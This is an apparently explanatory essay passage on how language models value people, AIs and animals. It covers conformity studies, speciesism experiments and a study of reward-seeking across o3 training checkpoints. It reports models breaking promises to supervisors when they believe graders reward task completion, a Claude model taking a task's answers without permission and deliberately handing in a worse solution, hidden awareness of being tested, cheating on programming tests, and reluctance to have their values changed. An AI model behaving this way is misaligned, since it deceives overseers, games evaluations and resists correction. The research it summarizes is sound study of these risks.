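Researchers can also test for loyalty by telling models who they are dealing with. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often 12 models went along with a majority. They did so 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about its members, and 17.4% of the time when told the members were fellow AIs. In a comparable 1990 study of people, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the person's own group, so by this measure the models had much less group loyalty than people do.

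A model could prefer AI-written prose and still care about the person who wrote the other version. But that person loses the sale whether or not the model cares, and a developer who trained the model to be kind might never notice the bias.

### A cleverer chimpanzee

If a model ranks beings by intelligence, it might put a superintelligence above people for the same reason it puts people above ants. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (*Speciesism in AI*, 2025) gave seven models the questions about sinking boats and medical rescues that psychologists had used to study how people rank animals. In the boat questions, the models nearly always chose to save one person rather than 100 dogs or pigs, and they favoured humans more strongly than adults do.

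In the medical questions, a human and a chimpanzee were both dying, and there was medicine for only one. To separate species from ability, the questions gave each of them high or low mental abilities but the same capacity to suffer. When their abilities were equal, all seven models said it was equally right to save either. When the chimpanzee was more able, five models saved the chimpanzee and the other two had no preference. People put the human first in every case.

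The models also applied this rule among humans. When asked to choose between a more able person and a less able one, nearly all of them clearly favoured the more able person, while people did so only slightly. This is the most worrying result, because any rule that favours the more able of two humans could also favour a superintelligence over both.

However, the questions included little about the patients beyond their species and abilities, so the models may have answered as if ability was supposed to decide the matter. Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether models would give as much weight to a plainly irrelevant trait if the question emphasized it. The questions were probably also in the models' training data. And a rule about who gets the last dose of medicine doesn't imply that the other patient counts for nothing.

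In another test, the models' answers followed human custom rather than the animals' intelligence. Four models had to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. They refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins, but went along in about 59% of cases for pigs, cows and chickens. Pigs are not obviously less intelligent than dogs, so the models presumably picked up the distinction from us. That is somewhat reassuring for people, since human writing defends humans more than any other animal. But a model that protects us because of custom might stop if the custom changed, and superintelligent machines could come to write most of the text that later machines learn from.

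### Weaker and stronger models

The most direct way to test whether AIs become more indifferent to people as they become more capable is to compare models of different ability. Mazeika and colleagues did this for several traits, using scores on the knowledge test MMLU to measure ability. More capable models had more coherent preferences. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a circle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models were also more opposed to AIs gaining power by coercion, the opposite of what we would expect if indifference grew with ability. But they were less willing to have their values changed later, so any bad values they had might be harder to correct.

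*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the finding about coherence with 20 newer models, which had to carry out the tasks they chose. The models preferred questions from people who seemed distressed and questions where they could help most, but they strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was equivalent to 310 rating points, so by the formula for chess ratings, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. Even if such a model seemed considerate, it might serve people badly when they need to hear bad news.

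Jotautaitė and colleagues found no consistent link between ability and attitudes to animals across 17 models. They showed the models about 1,000 statements that treated animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 30% of them morally wrong, while its two successors judged 19% and 21% wrong. Gemini models also became more accepting with each version. But a DeepSeek model that reasons before it answers judged more of the statements wrong than one that doesn't.

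None of these three studies measured whether concern for people itself falls as ability rises. Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret because companies don't train every model the same way. If the most capable models seem kinder, this may be because their developers worked harder to make them so. To see what greater ability does by itself, we would need to follow one model through its training.

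### One model, early and late

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closer to this in July. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, taken from different stages of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model can score well by doing what its users and developers want, or by working out what the grader checks. As long as the grader rewards what people want, both approaches lead to the same behaviour.

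To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then had to promise a supervisor that they wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and could complete their task only by breaking the promise. They broke it this often:

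| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing raised the odds of a broken promise about twofold for the early version and about 68-fold for the late version.

With more training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it thought would earn a high score. When it believed that the grader wanted honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one. The researchers found a similar trend with harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leaders, while their preference between users and leaders changed comparatively little.

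Reinforcement learning might also weaken a model's concern for people. A model could learn from human writing that people matter, then learn through reinforcement that only its score matters. It would then treat people well only where it expected a grader to reward that. It would resemble Bostrom's machine that calculates digits of pi, which cooperates for as long as cooperation gets it more digits. It might stop treating people well once it was too powerful for anyone to grade.

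Promises about an editing tool are limited evidence for this conclusion. The results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the public never used these versions. Safety training might prevent the problem, though Højmark and colleagues fear that it could instead teach a model what graders want to see. The effect also varies between models. Højmark and colleagues tested two others that had learned to cheat on programming tests, and measured how much beliefs about the grader changed each model's coding style. Learning to cheat increased that change from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

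### Models that suspect a test

The researchers used invented documents partly because a capable model might recognise an ordinary question about graders as a test. One model did, and reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. It therefore gave the answer a well-meaning model would give, but for the wrong reason. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic also reported that a Claude Mythos model got hold of a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

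A model may also think about graders without writing it down, so reading its written reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it has a grader in mind. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, though neither the prompts nor the model had mentioned grading.

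Suppose an indifferent model behaved well whenever it suspected a test, and half the time otherwise. If it suspected a test in 96% of trials, it would behave well in 98% of all trials. A model that cared about people might behave well in 99%. Researchers would need many trials to tell the two apart, but the difference would matter a great deal outside the laboratory, where the indifferent model would behave well only half the time if it didn't suspect a test.

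A model can consider that a situation might be a test without behaving differently because of it. Similarly, a conscientious employee may suspect that a customer is a mystery shopper and still treat them like anyone else. Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may break a promise to a supervisor it thinks is probably imaginary on the grounds that this would hurt nobody.
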